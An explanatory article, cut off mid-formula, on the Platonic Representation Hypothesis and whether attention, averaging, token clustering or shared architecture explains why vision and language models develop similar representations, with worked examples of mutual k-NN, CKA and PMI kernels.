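# Attention and Representational Convergence in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

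## What is the claim that AI models converge, and where does attention come in?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (PRH) is the conjecture that neural networks with different training data, objectives and designs represent the world in increasingly similar ways because they are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know outside objects only by their shadows on a wall. In the hypothesis, the shadows are images and sentences. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, explains the resemblance between vision and language models in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) by saying that "they're both shadows of the same world".

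According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models grow more similar as they get larger and more capable because they are converging on reality. Researchers call this growing similarity representational convergence. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) roughly accept that models converge but doubt this explanation. An internal state that correlates with dogs also correlates with the pattern of light that dogs reflect, and correlation alone cannot settle which of them the state stands for. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores are compatible with a weaker view, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

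Most of the large models in these comparisons are transformers, a type of network built around an operation called attention. Two networks might have similar representations because both have learned the structure of the world or, more mundanely, because both process their inputs with the same operation.

### How researchers compare two models

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes internally for an input such as a photograph or a sentence. Formally it is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\mathbb{R}^n$. Comparing two networks number by number is useless, since they may differ in size and nothing ties the fifth number in one to the fifth number in the other. Researchers compare relations between inputs instead. Huh and colleagues describe each representation by its kernel, a table of inner products:

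$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle$$

A large entry in a network's kernel means the network represents two inputs as similar. Two models are aligned to the extent that their kernels are similar. If a language model places "apple" near "orange", a vision model aligned with it places a picture of an apple near a picture of an orange.

Their main measure of agreement is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (mutual k-NN). For an input $i$, let $S_A(i)$ be the $k$ other inputs that model A places closest to it, and $S_B(i)$ the $k$ that model B places closest. The score for that input is the share of neighbours in common,

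$$m(i)=\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k},$$

and the score for the two models is the average of $m(i)$ over all inputs.

Suppose the inputs are photographs of eleven animals and $k=3$. For the dog, model A's nearest neighbours are the wolf, the fox and the cat, and model B's are the wolf, the cat and the sheep. Both lists include the wolf and the cat, so the dog scores 2/3. Neither the order of the three neighbours nor their distance from the dog affects the score.

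Two unrelated models have an expected score of 0.3 on this test by chance, because model B chooses three neighbours from ten other animals, and so each of model A's neighbours has a 3 in 10 chance of being in model B's set. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level for $n$ inputs and $k$ neighbours is $k/(n-1)$.

The other common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. It takes in the whole table of similarities at once. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' representations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. Then, in its linear form,

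$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are similar in the other, and the denominator scales the result to run from 0 to 1. Rotating either space, or stretching it evenly, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way: networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions along which their representations vary most), and they thought a measure should register this. The price is that a few such directions can dominate the score.

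The choice of similarity measure matters a lot for the PRH. Huh and colleagues began with CKA and saw only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data. They switched to mutual k-NN because CKA also counts how models relate unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They then built a hybrid that restricts CKA to near neighbours, and the trend grew clearer as they shrank the neighbourhood. Their case for convergence therefore rests mostly on local agreement, meaning agreement about which few inputs lie closest to a given one.

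### The main evidence

One of Huh and colleagues' two experiments compares 78 vision models with each other. They ran 1,000 images from Places-365, a dataset of scenes, through every model and computed mutual k-NN with $k=10$, for which the chance level is 10/999, or about 0.010. They also tested how well each model's representations worked on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, and counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. Models that solved many tasks were more aligned with one another, while the weak models' representations varied, a pattern Huh and colleagues describe by adapting the opening of *Anna Karenina*.

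The other experiment compares vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processes the pictures and a language model processes the captions. The score is high if pictures that lie close together in the vision model have captions that lie close together in the language model. Quanta Magazine reports that the test included five vision models and 11 language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher it scored with the vision models. This result made the hypothesis famous, and the reasoning behind it is reasonably sound. Models trained on the same dataset may agree because they have all learned its quirks. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned something about the world, and the evidence is stronger still when one model is trained on images and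 the other on text.

Yet the rise reaches only 0.16 on a scale whose maximum is 1. A picture and its caption have, on average, 1.6 of their ten neighbours in common. The chance level is 10/1023, or about 0.0098, which amounts to one shared neighbour for every ten pairs. So the models agree about 16 times as often as luck would have it, and still disagree about most neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give a formula for removing chance from a raw score $s$,

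$$\tilde{s}=\frac{s-k/n}{1-k/n},$$

which takes 0.16 down to about 0.15. This sum treats the score as a single comparison of one layer with another, whereas Huh and colleagues compared the layers of the two models pair by pair and kept the best match, which lifts the score that luck alone can produce and is one of several things that later work has corrected. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a set of real differences.

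Some researchers also doubt the trend. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with 55 language models and found that alignment levels off for recent models when model strength is measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Alexei Efros, a co-author of Koepke's who once advised three of the four MIT researchers behind the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain much the same information by design, and that most data in the world does not translate so easily.

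### What attention computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which in a text are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens.

The network first multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token $j$, and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. (Without the division, long vectors give very large products, and training slows down.) The softmax function then turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

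$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The new content for token $i$ is the weighted average of all the values, $o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$. If three tokens have scaled products of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the result consists mostly of the first token's value. A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original design used eight. In models that generate text, a mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

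A convolution, the basic operation of earlier vision networks, also combines information from several positions, but only within a small window and with weights that are the same for every input after training. Attention computes its weights separately for each input, and a single layer can connect any two positions.

At first, researchers used transformers mainly for language. Some vision networks also used attention, but only alongside convolutions or to replace a few parts of a convolutional network. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into patches and fed them to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. This model, the Vision Transformer (ViT), classified images very well after training on enough data. Since then, language and vision models have been able to use almost the same architecture.

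Attention is only one part of the transformer. In the design of Vaswani and colleagues, each layer also has a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately, expanding it from 512 numbers to 2,048 and then shrinking it back. Residual connections add the input of each step, attention and feed-forward, to its output, so each layer adjusts the existing vectors rather than replacing them. Layer normalisation keeps the vectors on a standard scale. Attention alone ignores token order, so the network adds a position code to each token's vector at the start.

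Any of these could make two transformers resemble each other. Convolutional networks can have residual connections too, and those in the 78-model study do, since they are ResNets (residual networks). A ViT and a ResNet differ in how they move information between positions, normalise, and divide up the image, but both carry a running sum from layer to layer.

### The proposed causes, and what they leave out

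Huh and colleagues trace convergence to three pressures, and attach each to a part of the standard training problem. Training picks, from a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, the one that minimises an average loss $\mathcal{L}$ plus a penalty $\mathcal{R}$:

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}(f,x)\right]+\mathcal{R}(f)$$

Task generality concerns the loss and the data. Each new task or data point adds a constraint, and fewer representations can satisfy many constraints than can satisfy a few. For example, fewer representations work for a network that must name objects, count them and judge their distance than for one that only names them.

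Model capacity affects $\mathcal{F}$, the set of functions a model can express. If a best representation exists, two small models may both be unable to express it and so learn different substitutes. Two large models are more likely to be able to express it, which makes them more likely to learn the same representation.

Deep networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, partly because of explicit penalties such as weight decay, but also without them. Huh and colleagues suppose that this simplicity bias gets stronger as models get larger. The bias matters because a very large model also has the capacity to fit its data in countless complicated ways that other models wouldn't share.

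"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" does not mention attention in any of its three explanations for convergence, or in its mathematical argument, which starts from how often events occur together. Its discussion of capacity explicitly states that larger models, "even of different architectures", should approach the same optimum. Landau and Keren also read the hypothesis as denying that technical properties of the models drive convergence. This is a strength of the hypothesis because it leads to a falsifiable prediction that large, capable models without attention should still develop much the same representations.

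Attention can still play a role, however, because the architecture determines which functions are in $\mathcal{F}$ and affects which of them are simple. If every laboratory uses transformers, their models may agree on the simplest fit partly because that fit is simple for a transformer.

Huh and colleagues concede something similar in their list of limitations. They write that researchers have collective preferences and often aim for systems that reason as humans do, which could produce convergence towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also cite the "hardware lottery", Hooker's term for when a design succeeds because it suits the available computers. Attention plausibly succeeded in this way. Vaswani and colleagues recommended it partly because an attention layer handles all $n$ tokens in a fixed number of sequential steps, while a recurrent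 network must step through them one after another. This makes attention well suited to chips that do many calculations at once.

The caveat is one paragraph long and does not mention attention by name, but the fact behind it appears early in the case for the PRH. Huh and colleagues introduce the question on the project page by observing that architectures and objectives for images, text and other signals "are becoming remarkably alike". They offer this as background to the convergence of representations, though it could just as well be a cause.

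### Which of the compared models contain attention

How serious the problem is depends on which models each experiment used, and the appendices of the 2024 paper list them. Among the training methods, contrastive learning pulls together the representations of related images and pushes apart those of unrelated ones. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, DINO trains on images without labels, and CLIP learns to match images with their captions.

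| Experiment | Models | Training | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 vision models | 17 ViTs | Classification on ImageNet-21k, masked autoencoding, DINO, CLIP | Yes |
| 78 vision models | 49 ResNet-18s | Contrastive learning on ImageNet-100, Places-365 and 47 realistic or synthetic image sets | No |
| 78 vision models | 11 ResNet-50s | Contrastive learning on ImageNet-1k, Places-365 and 9 synthetic image sets | No |
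| 78 vision models | 1 ResNet-50 | None (random weights) | No |
| Images and captions | Language models of the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families | Predicting the next token | Yes |
| Images and captions | ViTs of various sizes | Classification on ImageNet-21k, masked autoencoding, DINOv2, CLIP | Yes |

Of the 78 vision models, 61 have no attention, while every model in the test with captions has it. The caption test is more impressive with regard to data, because text and pixels have so little in common, but it can't be used to learn anything about architecture. The procedure even includes a step made for transformers, in which Huh and colleagues cut off the most extreme feature values because transformers tend to produce a few enormous ones.

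The 78-model study mixes architectures, but their training also differs. The ResNets learned by contrastive methods, and many learned from synthetic images, while the ViTs learned by a range of methods from large collections of photographs. Huh and colleagues sort the models by the number of tasks solved, not by architecture. If most of the strongest models are ViTs, which their training makes likely, then the tight cluster of strong models is also mostly ViTs, and the plot cannot show whether the models cluster because they are strong or because they share an architecture.

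However, every model in the caption test uses attention, so its presence alone cannot explain why alignment rises with language skill. CLIP models align with language models better than the other ViTs do, and lose some of that alignment after further training on ImageNet classification. Longer, more detailed captions also raise the alignment scores without any change to the models, so both training and input clearly affect alignment. Attention could still set the level from which alignment rises, or push models towards similarity more strongly as they get larger.

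Newer comparisons have the same problem. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. They paired different image encoders with the same predictor design, trained the predictors in five simulated environments, and used mutual k-NN to compare them with a reference model that had a small DINOv2 encoder. Predictors with other kinds of ViT encoder mostly became more similar to the reference during training, while the similarity of the one with a ResNet-18 encoder started low and stayed near that level.

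The ResNet-fed model's failure to align with the others may not be due to its encoder's lack of attention, because the ResNet-18 is also smaller than the ViTs and was trained differently. The model built on it was also poor at most of its tasks. It pushed an object into place in 26% of trials, against 68% to 90% for the others. The predictor, which is the part Li and colleagues compared, is a transformer in every model, so attention there was not enough to bring the ResNet-fed model into line.

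*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, among language models, architectural family predicted CKA better than training organisation or data source did. By CKA, three models that generate text from left to right were more similar to one another than any was to the encoder of FLAN-T5, in which tokens draw on context from both directions. Mutual k-NN did not separate the two groups. All four models use attention, so a lack of attention cannot explain why FLAN-T5 differs by CKA.

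Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, attribute much of the similarity they measured among language models to architecture, because models with random weights scored higher on CKA than trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing about reality, so their similarity cannot come from it. But an untrained transformer has residual connections, feed-forward layers and normalisation as well as attention, and the comparison does not show which of them is responsible.

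### Three claims about attention

"Attention causes convergence" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The claim may mean that attention is necessary, so that models without it would not converge, however large or well trained. It would be false if models without attention grew more alike as they improved and ended up with a similarity clearly above both chance and the level found in untrained networks. The claim is already hard to defend for vision. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment, two years before the transformer, in which Lenc and Vedaldi used a simple learned map to join part of one convolutional network to part of another trained on different images. The combined network still performed well. The 2024 experiment did not test the claim for agreement between vision and language, because all of its vision and language models used attention.

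A more modest claim is that attention strengthens convergence or speeds it up. Models without it would converge too, but they would be less similar at the same level of skill, or would need more data or parameters to become as similar. The comparison has to be between equally capable models, because weak models align poorly whatever their design. Defenders of the PRH could accept this claim if attention helps by making networks better at learning the structure of the world, since it would then speed up the convergence they predicted. They could not accept it if attention imposes its own geometry on whatever passes through it, because the resulting similarity would be poor evidence about the world.

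Or attention may make no difference to how similar the models are, and they may share it only because nearly everyone builds transformers. If so, replacing attention with another way of moving information between tokens, while keeping the data, objective, size and skill the same, would produce a model that agrees with the original about as well as two copies of the original trained from different random starts agree with each other. Neither of the 2024 experiments makes that replacement.

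## How could attention make two models' representations alike?

Two transformers trained separately learn different queries, keys and values, so attention may not do the same thing in both. It could make their representations alike only if some of its effects hold almost regardless of what each model has learned. The two candidates with mathematical support are averaging and the clustering of tokens. A looser idea is that attention gives images and text a common format.

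### Averaging

Suppose an attention head gives nearly the same score to every token. Softmax then turns the scores for $n$ tokens into weights close to $1/n$, and the head's output is close to

$$o=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}W_V x_j=W_V\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j\right),$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values. The queries and keys have dropped out. Two models could have entirely different ones and still both compute the mean of their inputs.

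Suppose each word in "cats chase mice", "cats eat fish" and "dogs eat fish" has a vector of length 1 at right angles to the vectors of all the other words. We ignore $W_V$ for now. If attention gives every word a weight of 1/3, the inner product of the first two sentences is 1/9 because they share one word, and that of the last two is 2/9 because they share two. "Dogs eat fish" is therefore the nearest neighbour of "cats eat fish" in every model with uniform weights.

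Now suppose model A puts a weight of 0.8 on the first word and 0.1 on each of the others, while model B puts the 0.8 on the last word. In model A, "cats eat fish" has an inner product of 0.64 with "cats chase mice" and 0.02 with "dogs eat fish". In model B, these inner products are 0.01 and 0.65. "Cats eat fish" now has a different nearest neighbour in each model, so its mutual k-NN score with $k=1$ drops from 1 to 0.

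Each model also has its own value matrix, which in an untrained model is random. One might expect this to destroy any agreement, but in high dimensions it mostly doesn't. If $W_V$ has $m$ rows and its entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(W_Vx)\cdot(W_Vy)\right]=x\cdot y.$$

If the vectors have length 1 and the matrix entries are normally distributed, the standard deviation around this mean is $\sqrt{(1+(x\cdot y)^2)/m}$. This is at most about 0.02 with 4,096 rows, but at least 0.58 with three. A large random matrix therefore changes the individual numbers but nearly preserves the table of inner products, which the similarity scores compare.

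Random word vectors in high dimensions are also nearly at right angles to each other, as in the example. So two untrained transformers that split text into the same tokens could both give similar representations to "cats eat fish" and "dogs eat fish" merely because they, in effect, count shared words.

If averaging makes representations alike, similarity between models should be high before training, and highest for inputs where attention spreads across many tokens. It should fall as heads learn to focus on different tokens. Training can also weaken the effect by changing the value matrix, which may come to stretch some directions and suppress others. Usama and Chang propose that averaging explains the similarity among the language models they studied, though their evidence is a correlation.

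### Does freedom to focus drive models apart?

Attention is flexible enough to do more than average, so it could just as well make models diverge. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a case of this in small networks that learn modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks place the numbers on a circle. Zhong and colleagues report that a network with ordinary learned attention uses it to multiply the two numbers' vectors, which adds their angles. They call this algorithm the Clock. A network with constant attention weights learns a different algorithm, the Pizza.

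The Pizza algorithm is averaging in its purest form. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets it out, the network takes the mean of the points at angles $ka$ and $kb$, where $k$ is a frequency that the network has learned:

$$\tfrac12\left(\cos ka+\cos kb,\ \sin ka+\sin kb\right)=\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The mean lies along half the angle of the sum, and the feed-forward layer then doubles that angle.

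Later work undercuts the claim that the two kinds of network differ. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied 703 trained networks and grouped their neurons by frequency. Networks with constant and learned attention both formed the same flat disc, the shape one gets by adding two points on a circle. The researchers also recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The distance between the distributions of these pairs for the two kinds of attention was only about 0.02.

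Their comparison included two designs without attention. One adds the vectors of the two numbers and passes the sum to a feed-forward network. It also formed a disc, at a distance of about 0.10 from constant attention and 0.12 from learned attention. The other joins the two vectors end to end and was the clear outlier, forming a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Whether a network summed its inputs or kept them separate mattered most in this task. That supports averaging as a source of similarity, but a network can average without attention. The task is also tiny, and with only two numbers to weigh, attention has few ways to specialise.

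### Clustering

Averaging over and over should make the tokens themselves alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that in a network made only of attention layers this happens extremely fast. Let $R_0$ be what remains of the input tokens after subtracting the single vector that best fits all of them, and $R_L$ the same remainder after $L$ layers. If $R_L$ is zero, all tokens are identical, a state called rank collapse. For one head per layer,

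$$\lVert R_L\rVert\le\left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}}\lVert R_0\rVert^{3^L},$$

where $\beta$ is a limit on the size of the weights and $d_k$ is the length of a key. If the factor in brackets is 1 and the remainder starts at 0.5, the bound after one, two and three layers is 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007.

The power of three arises because differences between tokens enter the computation three times. They affect the attention scores twice, through the query and the key, and enter again when the attention weights are applied to the tokens. As the tokens become alike, so do the rows of the attention matrix, until every token takes the same weighted average of the tokens. This average need not be uniform, and which tokens count most in it still depends on the model's weights.

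The theorem leaves out residual connections and feed-forward layers. A residual connection lets a token pass through a layer unchanged, and Dong and colleagues show that infinitely many settings of the weights then prevent collapse at any depth. Feed-forward layers slow collapse considerably, but layer normalisation doesn't help.

*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) keeps the residual connections and treats depth as continuous time, so tokens move like particles that attract one another. They form several clusters instead of one. If the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, and the queries and keys meet a positivity condition, tokens from almost every starting arrangement end at the corners of a convex shape with far fewer corners than there are tokens. In a case closer to trained models, where the value matrix stretches one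 direction more than any other, the tokens gather on at most three parallel planes (strictly, hyperplanes).

These results describe the limit of infinite depth, with tokens rescaled so that they don't grow without bound. They assume a model with one head, no feed-forward layers and the same weights in every layer. Most of this theory makes similar simplifications. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers also usually ignore positional encodings and let every token attend to all others, including later ones.

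Some studies use models closer to real transformers. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports that tokens cluster in the later layers of a trained 24-layer model, with or without feed-forward layers, although the experiment constrained the model's weight matrices to fit the theory. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) analyse a simplified transformer in which attention is fixed and only the feed-forward part learns. In this model, tokens cluster in the early layers and stay clustered through the middle layers. Near the output, the feed-forward layers can separate them again, because reducing the loss requires a particular final arrangement of tokens. If real transformers behave like this, any effect of clustering on the similarity between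 models should be strongest in the middle layers.

### Alike within a model, alike between models

Clustering of tokens inside one model doesn't imply that attention makes different models alike. The PRH is about whether two models arrange their inputs in the same way.

Two models' representations can differ even if the tokens of every sentence collapse to a single point in both models. One model may put the point for a sentence about dogs next to the point for a sentence about wolves, while the other puts it next to the point for a sentence about sofas. Representations can also be alike without any clustering. If a model's tokens never cluster, and a copy of the model has the same rotation applied to every vector, the mutual k-NN and CKA between the two are both 1.

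Clustering would create agreement only if different models sent the same inputs to corresponding places, and the theory gives little reason to expect that. Geshkovski and colleagues find that where clusters form depends on the starting tokens and that their type depends on the value matrix, which each model learns separately. If two models already relate their starting tokens in similar ways, clustering may preserve that similarity, but it would not be the source of it.

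A recent result suggests that the clusters are more specific to each model. In models that generate text, the first token draws only on itself, and in the simplified theory it turns towards the value matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction that the matrix stretches most. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that, when the matrix stretches every direction by a different positive amount, later tokens almost always end up pointing in that direction or its exact opposite. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproves this by showing that a token can settle elsewhere when the pull of earlier tokens balances the pull of its own value.

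In one of Yi's examples with two tokens, 38% of 20,000 random starts ended away from the expected axis. Another example has three stable clusters at least 90 degrees apart. Queries and keys therefore help determine where tokens gather, so two models could share a value matrix and still form different clusters.

Clustering could still raise a similarity score without creating real agreement between the models' representations. If it squeezed the representations of all inputs into a few directions, those directions would dominate the CKA score.

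### A common format for images and text

A ViT and a language transformer both receive a set of vectors and compute a score for every pair. This may make both models more likely to learn which things go together. Attention also compares tokens by dot product, which makes it useful for a network to store relatedness as an angle between vectors. The kernels used to test the PRH measure something very close to that angle.

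This is a conjecture. One weakness is that attention scores relate the tokens of a single input, whereas the kernels relate whole inputs. If the conjecture is right, a vision model with attention should align with language transformers better than an equally capable convolutional one.

Relating tokens in pairs is not peculiar to attention, however. A state-space model (SSM) reads a sequence in order and keeps a summary of it in a state of fixed size, where a transformer goes back to all the earlier tokens. Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models*, show that one can write attention, SSMs and recurrent networks in a common form, as a matrix with an entry for every pair of positions multiplied by the input. (Softmax attention fits the recurrent version of this form only if the state is infinitely large.)

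In Mamba, a prominent SSM, the resemblance goes further. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, write the output of its central layer for token $l$ as

$$y_l=\sum_{j\le l}A_{lj}\,x_j,$$

where each $A_{lj}$ contains the factor $x_l^{\top}S\,x_j$ for a learned matrix $S$. This is a comparison between two tokens, much like a query with a key. Mamba multiplies it by a term that shrinks with the tokens in between. So if comparing tokens in pairs is what brings vision and language models together, Mamba should benefit too.

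### Mamba's tokens also cluster

Nguyen and colleagues' main result is that the first token in a deep Mamba model attracts the others. They prove this for a model with residual connections and normalisation, assuming that the weights are the same in every layer, that all channels have the same step size and decay rate, and that $S$ is symmetric with $x_1^{\top}Sx_1>0$. Under these assumptions, the first token's vector stays fixed, and from almost any starting point every other token converges exponentially fast to that vector or its opposite. A further theorem allows the weights to change with depth, provided they converge.

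They also found that in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a trained language model without softmax attention, the equivalent of attention weights concentrates increasingly on the first token with depth. In the last layers, that token outweighs nearly all the others. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) finds rank collapse in Mamba-like models as well. The collapse occurs without the residual path even if layer normalisation remains, and it can be as fast as in pure attention if both are missing.

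Clustering seems to come from repeatedly mixing tokens, whether through attention or another mechanism. So if a model that used Mamba instead of attention still had representations similar to those of transformers, attention would not be necessary for the similarity, but clustering could still be its cause.

### Where the two designs should disagree

Attention and SSMs can both average and cluster, but they differ in retrieval. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) compare them in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, using a framework they call belief geometry. In their task, a model receives a stream of noisy examples of a hidden linear rule and must predict each next value. It has to match inputs with outputs, combine the evidence into an estimate of the rule (its "belief"), and find the input to which the estimate applies.

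In the hardest version, that input is an earlier one with the same label, or key, as the current step, and its distance from that step varies. With $R$ different keys, softmax attention can do well with a width that grows as $\log R$, while the selective SSMs they analyse need a state that grows almost in proportion to $R$. In experiments with 8 to 128 keys, transformers always reached a set standard with a width between 10 and 24, but Mamba-2 needed a steeply increasing width.

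SSMs do better than transformers when the relevant input is always the same number of steps back. Among the models that met the standard on one such task, the transformer using the least memory used 5.2 times as much as the Mamba-2 using the least.

Transformers also learned fairly flat weights over past examples, while Mamba-2 learned weights that decay exponentially with distance, regardless of which pattern suited the task. Initialising each model to favour the other's pattern largely closed the performance gap. Both can represent either pattern, but they learn different ones when trained from random initialisation.

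These results are about prediction error. Extending them to representations is a further inference, but a plausible one, because a model's representation of a text can't reflect a detail that its state has lost. Suppose a long story with dozens of characters ends by asking what one of them was carrying. A transformer can look up the character by name. An SSM with a small state may no longer store what the character was carrying, in which case its nearest neighbours for that text should differ from the transformer's. Those neighbours may also depend more on how the story ends, if Mamba's bias toward recent tokens carries over to ordinary language.

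Good retrieval could also make transformers' representations more like one another. This would fit the PRH, because models that can recover the same facts from a text can represent the same facts. The gap between transformers and SSMs should narrow as the SSM's state grows. It should also be small for short inputs such as picture captions, which contain little to look up, so a comparison based on captions could miss it.

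## Can convergence be explained without attention?

The mathematical argument for the PRH predicts convergence with or without attention. In the idealised world it describes, a model of images and a model of text must end up with the same kernel, whatever their architectures.

### From events to a shared kernel

The world in this argument is a sequence of discrete events, $z_1,\dots,z_T$. A model receives only observations of these events, such as pictures or words. Each kind of observation is a one-to-one function of the event, so an event always yields the same picture, and no other event yields that picture.

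Huh and colleagues then count which observations occur close together in time:

$$P_{\mathrm{coor}}(x_a,x_b)\ \propto\sum_{|t-t'|\le T_{\mathrm{window}}}\mathbb{P}(X_t=x_a,\,X_{t'}=x_b).$$

A contrastive learner has to tell two kinds of pairs apart. Positive pairs are observations from the same window, and negative pairs are observations drawn independently. The learner gives each observation a vector $f(x)$ and uses the inner product of two vectors as its score for how likely the pair is to be positive. If a share $p$ of the training pairs is positive, the best possible score is the logarithm of the odds,

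$$\log\frac{p\,P_{\mathrm{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{(1-p)\,P(x_a)P(x_b)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)}}_{\text{PMI}}+\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance.

Suppose a text yields 10,000 pairs of nearby words. "Ski" is the first word in 100 of them and "snow" is the second word in 200. If the words were unrelated, we would expect them to appear together in 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 pairs. If they appear together in 40, their PMI is $\ln(40/2)$, or about 3.0. Words that appear together less often than expected by chance have a negative PMI. When half of the training pairs are positive, the constant is zero, and the ideal inner product for "ski" and "snow" is also about 3.0.

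Now let a second learner see pictures of the same events. Each event has exactly one picture and one word, so the picture of skiing appears near the picture of snow exactly as often as "ski" appears near "snow". The PMI is again 3.0. The same holds for every pair of events, so the two kernels agree up to a constant:

$$\langle f_X(x_a),f_X(x_b)\rangle-c_X=K_{\mathrm{PMI}}(z_a,z_b)=\langle f_Y(y_a),f_Y(y_b)\rangle-c_Y.$$

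In this argument, the network is only the function $f$, which must be flexible enough to produce the right inner products. How it computes them does not matter, so a lookup table with a separate vector for every observation would work as well as a transformer.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. For images, they counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, computed the PMIs, and laid the colours out in three dimensions to match, without using a neural network. The layout roughly resembled human colour perception. It also roughly resembled the layouts from two transformer language models, even though only the language side used attention. The language test covered just 20 colour words.

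### Where the argument can fail

Even a perfect learner can't always reproduce the PMI kernel, because some tables of numbers are not the inner products of any set of vectors. Huh and colleagues give a demanding condition that guarantees that such vectors exist. For 1,000 events whose PMIs with one another vary by no more than 0.01, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence for an event with itself must be at least $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times the ratio for the least related pair. They call the condition "somewhat strict" and point out that models could converge without representing the PMIs exactly.

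Real observations also lose information. It is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photograph, and a caption leaves out most of what its picture shows. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) examines how this loss affects joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). Despite the name, a JEPA is a training method. It teaches a network of any design to give similar representations to two views of the same thing, called a positive pair. Again treating the network only as a function, the paper proves that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that their positive pairs relate the same states of the world and that the best solution is unique up to rotation.

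Their theorem weakens when a network uses some of its dimensions for details specific to one modality, such as the camera angle or the choice of words. If a network with 100 dimensions uses 20 of them for such details, its squared distance from any other modality's representation is at least 40 after the best rotation, on a scale where unrelated representations score 200. The choice of positive pairs largely determines how many dimensions encode these details. On the same texts, a JEPA that used different descriptions of the same scene as positive pairs needed 21.6 million samples to align with a vision model as well as next-token prediction did after 900 million. Architecture could also matter, if some designs discard wording or viewpoint more easily than others.

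Finite capacity is another opening for architecture, since networks that fall short of the optimum may do so in different ways. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, model a representation as

$$f_\theta(X)=A\,\bigl(Z(X)\odot M\bigr)+\eta.$$

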